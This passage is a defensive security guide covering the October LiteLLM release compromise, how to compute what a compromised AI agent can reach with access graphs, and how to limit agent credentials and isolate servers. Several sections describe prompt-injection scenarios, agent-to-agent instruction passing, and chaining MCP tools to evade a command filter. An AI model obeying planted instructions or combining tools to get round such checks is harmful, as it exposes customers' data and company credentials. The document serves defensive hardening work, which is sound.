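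| Two engineers' tokens approve the release | Keeping the office device in the rule | Slower releases | The release, after the attacker removes the rule |
| Users install the release at once | Waiting a day or more before installing new versions | Later bug fixes, and a separate route for urgent security updates | Nothing from this release |

Revoking the master key was the easiest of these, and LiteLLM had already decided to do it but failed to follow through. The company would have caught the omission if it had kept the incident open until someone tried the old key and confirmed that it no longer worked.

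But revoking the key would have stopped only an attacker who relied on it. An attacker could also have reached the owner's token through a flaw in the platform's software or a stolen employee password. Replacing that token with a limited one would have helped in all of these cases, and the agents never needed an owner's authority to propose a code change. Replacing the token is probably more worthwhile than revoking the key, but the first takes a day and the second a few minutes, so a company should be able to do both.

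Taking the engineers' tokens out of the build jobs would have done little by itself to fix the failed approval. The attacker would then have had to remove the approval rule with the owner's token, which would have left another entry in the log. That entry would have helped LiteLLM only if someone had been watching the log before the release went out.

### What the release stole and how many users it reached

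Version 1.107.0 stole cloud credentials, developers' secrets and keys for AI providers, as Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) reported on the day of the attack. Socket sells protection against malicious packages. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), which draws on an analysis by the security company SafeDep, reports that the release stole passwords saved in browsers and the provider keys in the gateway's own database as well. The release also installed a backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to get back in.

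As in one of the March versions, a startup file ran the malicious code whenever any Python program started. Because pip, the usual tool for installing Python packages, is a Python program, using it would also run the malicious code. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* therefore advises deleting the malicious files before using pip to reinstall version 1.106.2, and replacing every secret accessible from the computer.

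The Docker images had been safe in March, but this time they were malicious too. The affected labels included "latest", which LiteLLM moves to each new version. If the online shop's gateway had been set to fetch "latest" and had restarted at 12:30 UTC on October 21, it would have loaded the malicious version without anyone deciding to update, putting the shop's provider keys at risk. The same restart would have been harmless if the gateway had been set to fetch version 1.106.2. According to LiteLLM, customers running its private enterprise release weren't affected.

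*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package, which is the best available measure of the attack's scale. Martin writes that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users, but the download count doesn't establish that. As in March, automated build systems probably account for many of the downloads, while a single download onto a shared gateway can expose an entire company's keys. The count may also leave out people who used the Docker images.

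No organization had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release by October 26, when Martin's article appeared, but a company may not yet have noticed a theft or may prefer not to announce it. Wiz found evidence that, within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing Amazon cloud credentials stolen through the release to see which AI models they could be used to run, a pattern Wiz identified as LLMjacking.

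That was less than three hours after PyPI quarantined the package. A company that removed the malicious version that afternoon but waited until the next morning to replace its keys would not have prevented those first attempts.

### What LiteLLM changed afterward

LiteLLM first locked its public registries so that nobody could publish anything else. Once it suspected the attacker controlled GitHub accounts, it removed every member from its GitHub organization except one account it was confident the attacker hadn't reached. It also began revoking every token for every internal system and outside service, including tokens that showed no sign of theft. This was far more disruptive than revoking one key in May would have been, but LiteLLM could no longer be sure which credentials were safe.

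On October 30, the company published *What we are changing after October 21*, which described its further commitments and explained why its improvements after March hadn't prevented the second attack. Three days later, LiteLLM announced changes to how often it publishes releases and a trial of a version with long-term support. Slower releases could matter for security because the approval rule was relaxed under pressure to publish quickly.

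LiteLLM also replaced the key it used to sign Docker images. In mid-November, it switched to a method that doesn't need a stored signing key, which leaves attackers no stored key to steal. But the new method wouldn't necessarily prevent an attack like the one in October, when the attacker used the genuine release process to sign the malicious version.

The private registry that LiteLLM opened on November 12 addresses a different problem. LiteLLM (2026) argues that AI agents help attackers turn a public security fix into a working attack before users have time to update. The company will therefore provide fixes for the most severe flaws to registry users before publishing them. This gives those users time to update but leaves everyone else vulnerable for longer. The arrangement also depends on keeping attackers out of the registry, since anyone who got in could study a fix before most users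 had received it.

On November 23, LiteLLM announced that the security company Trail of Bits had finished reviewing its code, in a program run with OpenAI. The review may well have found serious flaws, but as far as the company's account shows, the October attacker didn't need one, because the master key and the owner's token both worked as designed. LiteLLM expected to release the fixes from the review over the following three to four weeks, so administrators should plan for several security updates to the gateway in December.

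## How to calculate what a compromised agent can reach

An agent's reach is everything an attacker can get to, directly or step by step, from one compromised component. To calculate it, a company has to work out what each credential leads to, and what an attacker could get to from there. A list of credentials alone is not enough. On LiteLLM's agent platform, such a list would have included a GitHub token, but not the public release that an attacker published 11 days after stealing the token. For a small deployment, someone who knows the permissions can calculate the reach on paper.

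### Drawing an access graph

An access graph is a map of a company's permissions. Its points, called nodes, are identities (the accounts of people and programs), credentials, machines, and resources such as databases and repositories. Its arrows, called edges, show how an attacker who controls one node can get to another:

- "Can read" means getting a node's contents. The support agent's server can read the storage key in its environment variables.
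- "Can act as" means making requests that a service accepts as coming from a particular account. Whoever has the storage key can act as the storage service account.
- "Can change code that runs as" means altering a program that has permissions of its own. A developer who edits the build script can make it do anything the build process is allowed to do.

Changed code is an easy route to overlook because the attacker may not need to steal a key. GitHub's build system can prove to a cloud provider which repository it is working for, and the provider then issues a temporary credential. A scanner would find no cloud key in the repository, but anyone who can run a changed build there can use the cloud account. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for GitHub in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) summarizes an intrusion of this type, first reported by Google Cloud. The attackers controlled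 a GitHub account, took another token from a GitHub secret, and used it to reach the victim's production cloud through this arrangement. SpecterOps sells BloodHound, software that looks for such paths.

Each edge should point in the direction an attacker would move (Robbins, 2025, *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples*). An employee who joins an administrators' group gains the group's permissions, but the group gains no control over the employee, so the edge runs from the employee to the group. Similarly, the edge to the build process should start at an account that can change the code. If it started at the repository, the map would wrongly show that anyone who can read the code can also change what the build process runs.

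### Searching the graph

Reach is the set of nodes an attacker can get to by following edges from a chosen starting node. A breadth-first search finds them all:

1. Write the starting node on a list of reached nodes and put it in a queue.
2. Take the first node out of the queue.
3. Follow every edge that leaves it. If an edge leads to a node that isn't on the list yet, add that node to the list and to the end of the queue.
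4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty.

The search always ends, even if the graph contains loops, because no node enters the queue twice. It also never removes a node from the list of reachable ones, because an attacker who gains one credential doesn't normally lose another. Researchers call this property monotonicity, and *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (2026) credits Ammann and colleagues with using it to make large attack graphs manageable. In practice, a company that notices a theft may revoke its keys, so the search describes what an attacker can reach if nobody notices.

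### The support agent's reach

Suppose the online shop's agent server holds four credentials: a model key, a storage key for 40 buckets (containers for files in cloud storage), a database login, and a GitHub owner's token for 60 repositories. The repositories share a build process that can use the production cloud account and publish to a package registry, where other people install the shop's free plugin. The search starts from the server.

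| Round | Nodes added | Edges followed | Resources so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's server | None | 0 |
| 1 | Model key, storage key, database login, GitHub token | Can read | 0 |
| 2 | Model account, storage service account, database user, GitHub owner's account | Can act as | 1 |
| 3 | 40 buckets, the order database, 60 repositories | Can read | 102 |
| 3 | The build process | Can change code that runs as | 102 |
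| 4 | Production cloud account, package registry | Can act as | 104 |

The model account counts as a resource because a thief can spend money through it. The total is 1 + 40 + 1 + 60 + 1 + 1 = 104 resources. The full reach is 113 nodes, but the total excludes nine of them (the server, the four credentials, the other three accounts and the build process) because they only lead to something else. Excluding them keeps the score from rising just because someone drew the map in more detail.

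In *Taming the Attack Graph* (2025), a SpecterOps researcher uses the term "credential watering hole" for a single server that holds credentials for many services. The researcher's example was a program that scans GitHub for secrets, but the term fits an agent's server equally well.

Now suppose the shop restricts the agent to one model account, one bucket, one read-only view of the database, and pull requests to one repository whose builds expose no secrets. Its reach falls to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. The builds must expose no secrets because many projects automatically test a proposed change before anyone accepts it, and the test may run the proposed code. If that test could read a publishing token, the agent could reach the package registry by opening a pull request.

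Such a large cut may be realistic. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed, and a vendor's estimate that identities used only 1% of their permissions. Some unused permissions are there for emergencies, but a support agent is unlikely to need an owner's token even then.

### Why a plain count misleads

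The count treats an empty bucket the same as the order database, so the fall from 104 to 4 exaggerates some improvements and hides others. A better score weights each resource by the harm its loss would cause, and the shop might use a scale from 0 to 100. These weights are invented and assume that 39 of the 40 buckets are empty.

| Resource | Weight | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|---|
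| Production cloud account | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Package registry | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Order database | 60, or 10 for a view without names and addresses | 60 | 10 |
| Repositories | 1 each | 60 | 1 |
| Bucket of customers' photos and invoices | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 39 empty buckets | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model account | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | 325 | 36 |

The shop can then compare the changes it made.

| Change | Resources removed | Points removed |
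|---|---|---|
| The storage key opens one bucket instead of 40 | 39 | 0 |
| The database login opens a limited view | 0 | 50 |
| The agent proposes changes to one repository instead of owning 60 | 61 | 239 |

Limiting the storage key prevents no harm, even though it removes 39 resources from the count. The shop prevents a good deal of harm by limiting the database login, which leaves the count unchanged. The bucket of photos and invoices now accounts for more than half of the remaining points in the weighted score, so the shop might next let the agent open only the files that belong to the current complaint.

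The edge from the GitHub owner's account to the build process was the most important when measured by consequence. It led to only two more resources, but they account for 180 of the 325 points. Removing only that edge would have lowered the number of reachable resources from 104 to 102, so someone looking for a large drop in that number might have left the edge in place. The shop also has to replace the owner's token, because an owner may be able to change the rules and restore the edge. Any access graph needs to treat permissions that create other permissions differently from ordinary access. *CloudLens* (2024), a model of cloud permissions, records them separately.

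The effects of separate changes don't always add up as they do here. The calculation assumes that the production cloud account contains neither the buckets nor the database. If it contained all 40 buckets, limiting the storage key alone would put none of them out of reach, because an attacker could still get to them through the build process. The shop should therefore repeat the search for each combination of changes it is considering.

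Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, graphed almost 200,000 machines in a large organization, along with the accounts and groups that could control them. They chose 1,000 machines at random and found that from 981 of them, an attacker could have taken over more than 1,000 others. Their software looked for small sets of edges whose removal would split the graph into separate parts. After 1,745 changes that the researchers judged practical, only 41 of 1,000 starting points still led to more than 1,000 machines. Simpler rules, which targeted the groups and accounts with the most members, logins or administrative rights, left more than 240 such starting points even when combined.

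Someone has to choose the weights, and a manager who wants a project approved can give the database only a 10. The total can also mislead, because 100 trivial repositories add up to as many points as the production cloud account. It helps to have each resource's owner, rather than the team that built the agent, set its weight, and to report the most damaging single resource next to the total.

### How long the access lasts

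The shop should also record when each credential expires, because a "can act as" edge disappears once its credential stops working. Suppose the original GitHub token were valid for only an hour. A thief who copied all four credentials but didn't try them until the next morning could reach 42 resources instead of 104, because the repositories, the cloud account and the registry would be inaccessible.

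A short token lifetime helps much less if the thief acts at once, because within the hour they could copy the repositories or use the token to create another way in. An intruder who is still on the server can also take each new token as it arrives. The shop should therefore calculate reach both for the moment of the theft and for a day later. Multiplying the points by the number of days would be misleading, because copying a database may take only minutes.

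In Heat-ray's graph, a machine could act as any user who had logged in to it. Dunagan and Simon's team ignored when these logins happened, pessimistically assuming that people would return to the same machines. They then tested the opposite assumption, that each login exposed credentials only at that moment and was never repeated. An attacker starting from a typical machine could still have taken over more than 700 others within a day. Short-lived credentials can therefore still let an attacker reach very far if enough of them pass through the same machines.

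### What the search misses

A search can follow only the edges that somebody has drawn on the map. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat et al., 2026) describes a test of a proprietary assistant that fixed bugs on GitHub. Once the testers controlled the assistant's container, they found that it could open cloud storage holding copies of other customers' repositories. A map based on the permissions for one repository would have missed this access. The best way to find such edges is to log in to the agent's environment and test what you can reach from there, preferably with someone who didn't build it.

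Some edges on the map may not exist in practice. Robbins acknowledges that BloodHound can show a path that a firewall would block, because its data collector for Windows networks doesn't gather firewall rules. False paths waste a reviewer's time, but they are usually less dangerous than missing ones.

A plain breadth-first search also misses access that requires two things at once. SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* gives the example of two Windows permissions that are harmless separately but together allow an attack on the whole network. At LiteLLM, publishing a release required tokens from two engineers. The shop can cover such cases with rules of the form "A and B together give C". If A and B are both on the list when the search ends, the shop adds C and continues the search from there, until neither an edge nor a rule adds anything.

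An attacker can often combine an agent's tools to do what no single tool allows. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an MCP server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but rejects dangerous ones. The command tool doesn't check what is inside a file, so an attacker can write a forbidden command to a file with the first tool and run the file with the second. A reviewer who examined either tool alone might approve it.

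Zha and colleagues used software to analyze 10,121 MCP servers, and it reported 27,123 possible flaws, 31% of which involved several tools. They checked 20 of the multi-tool reports by hand and confirmed 19. In all 19, the harm depended on combining tools, because using only the last one never produced the same harm. The 31% is a share of what the software reported and doesn't measure how common these flaws are.

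Adding a tool can therefore increase an agent's reach by more than the tool's own permissions suggest. An agent with ten tools can use one after another in 90 different ordered pairs, and an eleventh tool adds 20 more. Reach can also grow without any change to the agent, for example when a developer gives the build process another secret. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) studied how programs' permissions changed over time in a large Microsoft cloud environment and found lasting patterns of growing privilege that a single check would miss. The shop should record the date of its score of 4 and repeat the search after any change to the tools, permissions or build process.

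### Possible access and probable access

Reach includes everything an attacker could get to, however unlikely each step is. Other methods estimate how likely an attack is to succeed. *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011) assigns likelihoods to individual steps and propagates them through the attack graph. If three independent steps each succeed half the time, an attacker has a 12.5% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of completing all three.

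These numbers are hard to obtain for AI agents. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) builds attack graphs for multi-agent applications, using rules that can require several conditions. For example, an agent is open to prompt injection if it receives users' input, runs on a vulnerable model and lacks a filter. *ATAG* multiplies an attack's success rate by its impact to get a risk score for each agent. But its database has only 44 records, drawn from three papers and the team's own tests, and a success rate measured on one model may not apply to its successor. It also estimates impact by counting an agent's interactions, which has the same weakness as counting buckets.

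A network-wide average can hide how much an attacker could reach from the agent's server. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) defines a "blast-radius estimate" as the share of a network an attacker is expected to compromise, averaged over every possible starting point. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, and an attacker on the agent's server is certain to reach all of them, while an attacker on any other machine can get no further. The estimate is (1,000 + 999) ÷ 1,000,000, or about 0.2%. This is a reasonable summary of the whole network but a terrible guide to whether the agent's server is safe.

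Possible access is a better basis than probability for setting an agent's permissions, because a company can remove an unnecessary token without estimating how likely someone is to steal it. Probabilities are more useful for choosing which dangerous paths to close first when there are too many to close at once.

### Measures designed for agents

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) proposes measuring the privilege-escalation distance, which is the smallest number of steps from untrusted input to a privileged action. A breadth-first search also gives this number, because it finds nearer nodes first. In the shop's original design, the production cloud account is four steps from the server. A longer distance should mean more barriers, but the measure treats every step as equally difficult, so four weak barriers look safer than one strong one. The paper also proposes recording the time from the start of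 an incident to its containment, which reach does not measure.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives each resource a harm weight from 0 to 1 and each agent a budget. An agent's "maximal blast radius" contains every resource that it has permission to use and whose weight fits within its remaining budget. When an agent delegates part of a task, the second agent receives no more permissions or budget than the first has left. Muruaga proves that delegation can't increase the blast radius, provided that a system outside the agents tracks the budgets. This makes the measure useful for enforcing limits while agents are working. However, it doesn't trace the steps from a repository to a cloud account, so a company would still need an access graph to set the repository's weight sensibly.

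The three edges in the shop's graph don't cover one agent misleading another. Suppose the support agent summarizes complaints, and a coding agent with a developer's permissions reads the summaries to find bugs. An instruction planted by a customer could pass from the first agent to the second. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) draws an edge between two agents if their permissions are far enough apart in the company's structure and they can either communicate directly or one can write something the other reads. Two resources that share only the company have a distance of 0.5. If they are in the same department, the distance is 0.125, and each further level they share divides it by four. Parisel multiplies the distance by up to 2 for sensitive resources, and the company chooses the threshold above which an edge counts.

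The shop could use a simpler version by adding a fourth edge, "can send text to". This edge would mean only that a planted instruction could get to the coding agent, not that the agent would follow it. Adding it would expand the support agent's reach from 4 resources to include everything the developer's credentials can open.

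## How to limit an agent's credentials and isolate its servers

An access graph shows which routes lead from an agent to something valuable. A company can close some of these routes by changing the agent's credentials, and others by restricting what the agent's server can run and connect to. How much each measure helps depends on what the attacker controls. Someone who plants instructions in a customer's message controls what the agent requests, while someone with remote code execution controls the server and everything stored on it.

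### One order lookup, done four ways

Suppose the online shop puts its order database behind an order service, a program that answers requests over the shop's network. A customer asks where their kettle is, and the support agent has to look up order 1042.

The quickest way to give the agent access is a static key that several programs share and that stays the same until someone replaces it. The developer stores it in an environment variable, Langflow attaches it to the request, and the order service checks that it is valid. An attacker who controls the agent's instructions can look up any order that the key and the agent's tools allow. If a tool can read files or run commands, the attacker may also get the agent to print the key. An attacker who controls the server can copy the key and use it from anywhere. The shop may hesitate to replace the key because every other program that uses it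 would stop working.

Some API keys can be restricted, such as LiteLLM's virtual keys, which have budgets and lists of permitted models. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the agency's identity specialists, is therefore too sweeping when it says that API keys give broad access without scopes. The post also objects that the keys don't prove who is presenting them, which is true of every API key.

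The developer could instead give the agent a person's own token, for example the support manager's. The order service then treats the agent's request as the manager's and returns the order. An attacker who controls the agent's instructions can misuse any of the manager's access that the agent's tools can reach. An attacker who controls the server can take the token and act as the manager from another computer, and the order service will log those requests under the manager's name. The agent also stops working when the manager leaves and the company closes the account.

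A separate agent identity gives the support agent its own account. Before the lookup, the agent proves its identity to an authorization server and receives a token that works only at the order service, permits only reading orders and expires after 15 minutes. An attacker who plants instructions can then misuse only that permission. An intruder on the server can copy the token and request another when it expires.

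With a credential broker, the agent asks a separate service to look up order 1042. If the broker allows the request, it adds the credential, calls the order service and returns the answer. The agent never receives the credential, so it can't print it. An attacker who plants instructions or takes over the server can still make any call the broker allows. The shop's LiteLLM gateway already acts as a broker for model keys.

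| Type of access | Attacker controls the instructions | Attacker controls the server | After the shop removes the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared static key | Misuses the agent's tools and may obtain the key | Copies the key | The copy works until someone revokes the key |
| Person's own token | Misuses the tools with that person's permissions | Copies the token and acts as that person | The copy works until the token expires or someone revokes it |
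| Separate identity, 15-minute tokens | Misuses the tools within the agent's own permissions | Uses the current token and requests more | A copied token works for up to 15 minutes |
| Credential broker | Misuses the calls the broker allows | Makes the same calls directly | Nothing works, unless the thief also copied a reusable login for the broker |

Prompt injection does similar damage under all four arrangements if the permissions are the same, because an attacker can make the agent use a credential without seeing it. A static key that can read only delivery dates may therefore be safer against prompt injection than a broker that holds an administrator's password. The separate identity and the broker help most after a server break-in, when the shop wants the credentials the thief copied to stop working.

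### How OAuth lets an agent act for a person

An agent sometimes has to act for a particular employee. OAuth, the standard that MCP uses for authorization, has an extension called token exchange for this. Suppose a support worker asks the agent to draft a reply about order 1042:

1. The worker logs in through the shop's identity provider, the system that manages staff accounts.
2. The agent sends the authorization server proof of the worker's login and of its own identity, and asks for access to the order service.
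3. The authorization server checks what the worker may do and what the agent may do on the worker's behalf.
4. It issues a short-lived token that names the worker as the "subject" and the agent as the "actor".
5. The order service checks the token's signature, expiry date, intended service and scope, then returns the order.

The token should permit only what both the agent and the worker using it are allowed to do. If the worker can't see payment details, the agent shouldn't fetch them for that worker, even if it can do so for the finance team. This removes one cause of the confused-deputy problem. The log can also show the names of both the agent and the worker.

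OAuth doesn't ensure that an agent's permissions are sensible. An agent can request access to everything the worker can do, and a badly configured authorization server will grant it. Ordinary scopes are also coarse, since "read orders" usually covers every order. The Rich Authorization Requests extension lets a program request more specific permissions, such as refunding up to $50 on order 1042.

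Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. Another extension, DPoP, ties a token to a private key held by the program that requested it. The program signs each request with the key, and the service rejects the token without a valid signature. A token that leaks into a log is useless without the key. But if the key is stored in a file on the same server as the token, an intruder can copy both.

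### How SPIFFE identifies running software

Token exchange doesn't determine how the agent proves its own identity. If the agent uses a password stored in an environment variable, the shop has only moved the static secret. A broker has the same problem, since a thief who steals the agent's broker password may be able to send the broker requests from another computer.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives running software an identity that other programs can verify. SPIRE is a set of programs that implement it. The shop's administrator first registers how to recognize the support agent, for example as a program running under a certain account on a certain group of machines. When the agent requests its identity, a SPIRE helper on the same machine uses the operating system to identify the calling process. If the process matches the registration, the helper gives it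 a short-lived certificate, which the agent can present to the authorization server or the broker. The developer doesn't have to store a password for the agent.

These checks establish which program is running, but they can't detect that someone is manipulating it, so an intruder who runs code inside the agent's process also passes them. On VulnCheck's honeypot, the credential thief was present for ten days before collecting any keys. In that time, an intruder could obtain 960 consecutive 15-minute tokens (10 × 24 × 4). Short lifetimes limit the damage from a copied token, but to stop an intruder who is still on the server, the shop has to shut the server down or withdraw the agent's identity.

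SPIFFE also suits a company's servers better than its developers' laptops. Ganesan writes that workload identity systems such as SPIFFE fit laptops poorly and don't account for a person who approves an action.

### Checking every request

A company can check an agent's permissions once, when the agent starts, or before each action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the risk of checking only at start-up with a hypothetical support agent that looks up customers' accounts. The company adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its permissions, and the system grants broad access at start-up. An attacker later compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on the earlier decision, the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then move on to neighboring agents that handle billing and refunds.

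A fresh check would determine whether this agent may take this action on this record for this person now. For the kettle lookup, the order service would check that order 1042 belongs to the customer in the conversation. The service has to take the customer's identity from the website's login rather than from the model. If the model fills in the customer's name, a planted instruction can make it fill in another customer's name.

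The check also has to cover what the caller is allowed to do. Older versions of LiteLLM's gateway checked callers' keys before running MCP test commands, but not whether the callers were administrators. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends using fixed rules outside the model to check the destination, the type of request, the amount of data and the user's rights.

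If the order service consults a central policy service on each request, lookups take longer, and they fail when the policy service is down. Checking only the token's signature avoids both problems, but the order service may then accept a token for some minutes after the shop has withdrawn the permission. The shop could reasonably accept that delay for delivery dates and use the central check for refunds.

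### What NIST has published so far

A February 2026 NIST concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposes a project on identifying agents, authorizing them, linking them to the people they act for, logging their actions, and tracking where their prompts and data came from. The paper considers OAuth and SPIFFE, among other standards. NIST plans to produce a practical guide with working examples, which it would build in its laboratories from commercial products.

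The paper mostly raises questions, such as how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict when deploying it. It starts with three uses inside companies: office work, security, and software development. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

The project was still being planned in late 2026. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November 10 talk by one of the paper's authors, reports more than 600 formal responses and describes the demonstration project as "planned". The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gives the status as "Soliciting Comments". The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the paper had "AI". NIST has released a summary of the responses and now accepts comments continuously, but the page still lists a draft project description as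 a future step.

Companies can already use some related work. On September 15, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. The guidelines, which are for federal agencies and cloud providers, cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). On October 27, NIST also published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on agent identity.

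The underlying standards are still changing too. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that identifying agents came up repeatedly at a recent meeting of the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and that much of the discussion was about old problems. The shop needn't wait for the new standards, because OAuth and short-lived tokens already work.

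### A test of a credential broker

On September 27, 2026, Kenney and Ahmadi's team tested whether code running next to a broker could find the credentials the broker used. All five authors work for Corvic, which makes the broker they tested, Security Vault.

The team ran code in the product's sandbox and gave it one connection at a time, first to FRED, an economic data service, and then to GitHub. In these black-box tests, the team observed the product's behavior from the sandbox without examining how it worked inside. The team wrote down the expected result of each of the 16 checks beforehand.

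Some checks looked for credentials in environment variables, files and the program's own requests. Others sent requests to three "echo" websites, which return whatever they receive, to see whether the broker would attach a credential to a request going to the wrong destination. The team also called OpenAI's service while only the GitHub connection was available. Finally, the team checked that an authorized GitHub request worked, because the leak tests could also pass if the sandbox had no internet connection.

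All 16 checks came out as expected. The GitHub request succeeded although the code contained no credential. None of the 20 environment variables appeared to hold a secret, and the echo sites received no GitHub or FRED credential. OpenAI's service refused the call because it carried no credential.

The FRED connection failed because the broker was configured to send the key in a request header rather than in the request's web address, where FRED expects it. No secret leaked, and the paper discloses the failure. But the 16 passes include the working GitHub connection, while the broken FRED connection wasn't counted as a failure. The score therefore measures how well the product hid credentials in these tests, and is weak evidence of how reliably it connects to services.

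The paper doesn't compare the product with another broker or with an agent that holds an ordinary key. Its only before-and-after comparison uses the team's own ratings, which multiply likelihood by impact, each scored on a five-point scale.

| Threat | Rating without the broker | Rating with the broker |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Code finds a credential on the server | 20 | 4 |
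| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Planted instructions redirect the agent | 25 | 12 |
| A connection has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |

These numbers are opinions from people selling a product, but the last row is a useful concession. An agent can still delete a repository through a broker if the broker's token allows it. If the shop's broker is allowed to email customers, a planted instruction could make it send them a link to a fake payment page, even though the email password stays secret.

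Kenney and colleagues write that the most valuable next step would be to run an established set of prompt injection tests against an agent that uses a broker. They didn't test what happens when a website redirects a request or when an attacker controls an approved destination, and they didn't verify how the product encrypts stored tokens or separates customers.

A broker, like a model gateway, puts many credentials in one place, so it matters how the product stores tokens. The paper gives the example of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and applications. In June 2024, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected unauthorized access to secrets users had stored for their applications, and it advised affected users to replace their credentials. The shop should run its broker on a separate machine from the agent, with fewer programs and administrators.

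### Keys that can't leave the hardware

Ganesan's proposed Agent Authenticator borrows from passkeys, which let people log in without passwords. A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that the browser uses only on the website they were created for. The private key often stays in secure hardware. Agents can't use passkeys directly because a person has to confirm each login, usually with a fingerprint or a PIN.

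In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator signs requests for the agent:

1. The authenticator creates a key for one service inside the computer's security chip. The service receives only the matching public key.
2. A person uses their own passkey to sign a "mandate", which lists the services and actions the agent may use, when the permission ends, and which actions need fresh approval.
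3. When the agent wants to act, the program that launched it tells the authenticator which service the connection actually leads to. The model can't choose this, so planted instructions can't make the authenticator sign for a lookalike site.
4. The authenticator compares the action with the mandate. For a risky action, it first sends a description to the person's phone, and the person's approval covers that action only.
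5. The service checks the signature and the mandate, then issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key.

A thief can't copy the private key or use the token on another computer. But someone who controls the agent's instructions can still misuse every service the mandate permits, until the design requires approval.

An attacker on the same computer could ask the authenticator to sign something. The authenticator is supposed to sign only requests that come from a process it launched or from a descendant of one. Ganesan acknowledges that an attacker with administrator rights could defeat this check. It may also fail in the more ordinary case of an agent installing a malicious package, because the package's installation script descends from the agent's own process and could look legitimate. The mandate and the approvals would still restrict the script.

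The design also assumes that attackers haven't compromised the company's identity provider and that the approver doesn't knowingly allow something harmful. For services that don't accept the design's signatures, the authenticator would fall back on a broker that obtains ordinary tokens and hides them from the model. Ganesan's security analysis is informal, and nobody can measure how well the design works or how much it slows an agent down until someone builds a full version.

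*Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a related product, a platform that combines limits on running agents with optional hardware monitoring. Monitoring an agent from hardware is different from keeping its keys there, so the product isn't evidence that Ganesan's design works.

### Isolating the server part by part

Even with credential controls, an intruder on the agent's server may still be able to attack other machines from it. Isolating the server blocks some of these attacks, and one form of isolation also makes the server harder to break into.

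An agent that serves the public doesn't need a public server of its own. With private network access, the shop's website accepts a customer's message and forwards it to Langflow over an internal network. Staff reach Langflow's login page through a VPN, an encrypted connection that requires its own login. Scanners then can't find the Langflow server. The website should forward only the message and build the rest of the request itself. In attacks using CVE-2026-33017, the hostile code was in an optional part of the request, so a website that forwarded whole requests would have let it through. Private access doesn't stop planted instructions or malicious packages.

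Langflow should also run as a non-root process. Root is the administrator account on Linux and can change almost anything on the machine. The cryptocurrency miner on VulnCheck's honeypot switched off the audit log, which an intruder in an ordinary account normally can't do. But that intruder can still read every key that Langflow can read, so the broker should run under a different account even if the shop can't afford a separate machine.

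Sandboxing confines code to the files, network connections and computing power it needs. Linux can give a process its own restricted view of the system and cap its use of memory and processors. For Langflow, the shop would run each component's code in a temporary sandbox that contains the order record but no keys or passwords. A sandbox confines only the code that runs inside it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called IronClaw that sandboxes the tools it runs directly, but not those it calls through an MCP server.

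Cloud servers have another easily overlooked source of credentials, the metadata service. This is an internal address where a program on a rented server can request information about that server. If the shop has attached a service account to the server, the response can include a temporary credential for that account. An intruder can therefore get into the cloud account even if no key is stored on the server, and can request another credential when the first expires. An agent following planted instructions might even request the credential through a tool that fetches web pages.

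Amazon's newer version of the metadata service requires an extra step that defeats many simple page-fetching tools, but it doesn't stop someone who can run code. Attaching no service account to the agent's server is safer, as is blocking the metadata service's address for the agent and its sandboxes. The block may need an exception for SPIRE, which can use the service to identify the machine. In Corvic's test, requests to Amazon's and Google's metadata services got no answer within six seconds, which shows they were unreachable at the time, but the team doesn't treat this as proof of permanent isolation.

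A firewall that allows only listed outbound destinations makes theft harder. The support agent's server needs to contact only the gateway, the order service and the photo storage, so the firewall can block everything else. This would have stopped the malicious LiteLLM packages of March 2026 from sending stolen keys to their lookalike address. The list is weaker when it includes a service that anyone can use. The attackers in the Nx case put stolen secrets in a public GitHub repository, so a firewall that allowed GitHub would probably have let the secrets out. To restrict an agent to particular repositories or storage buckets, the shop needs a control that inspects the request as well as the destination.

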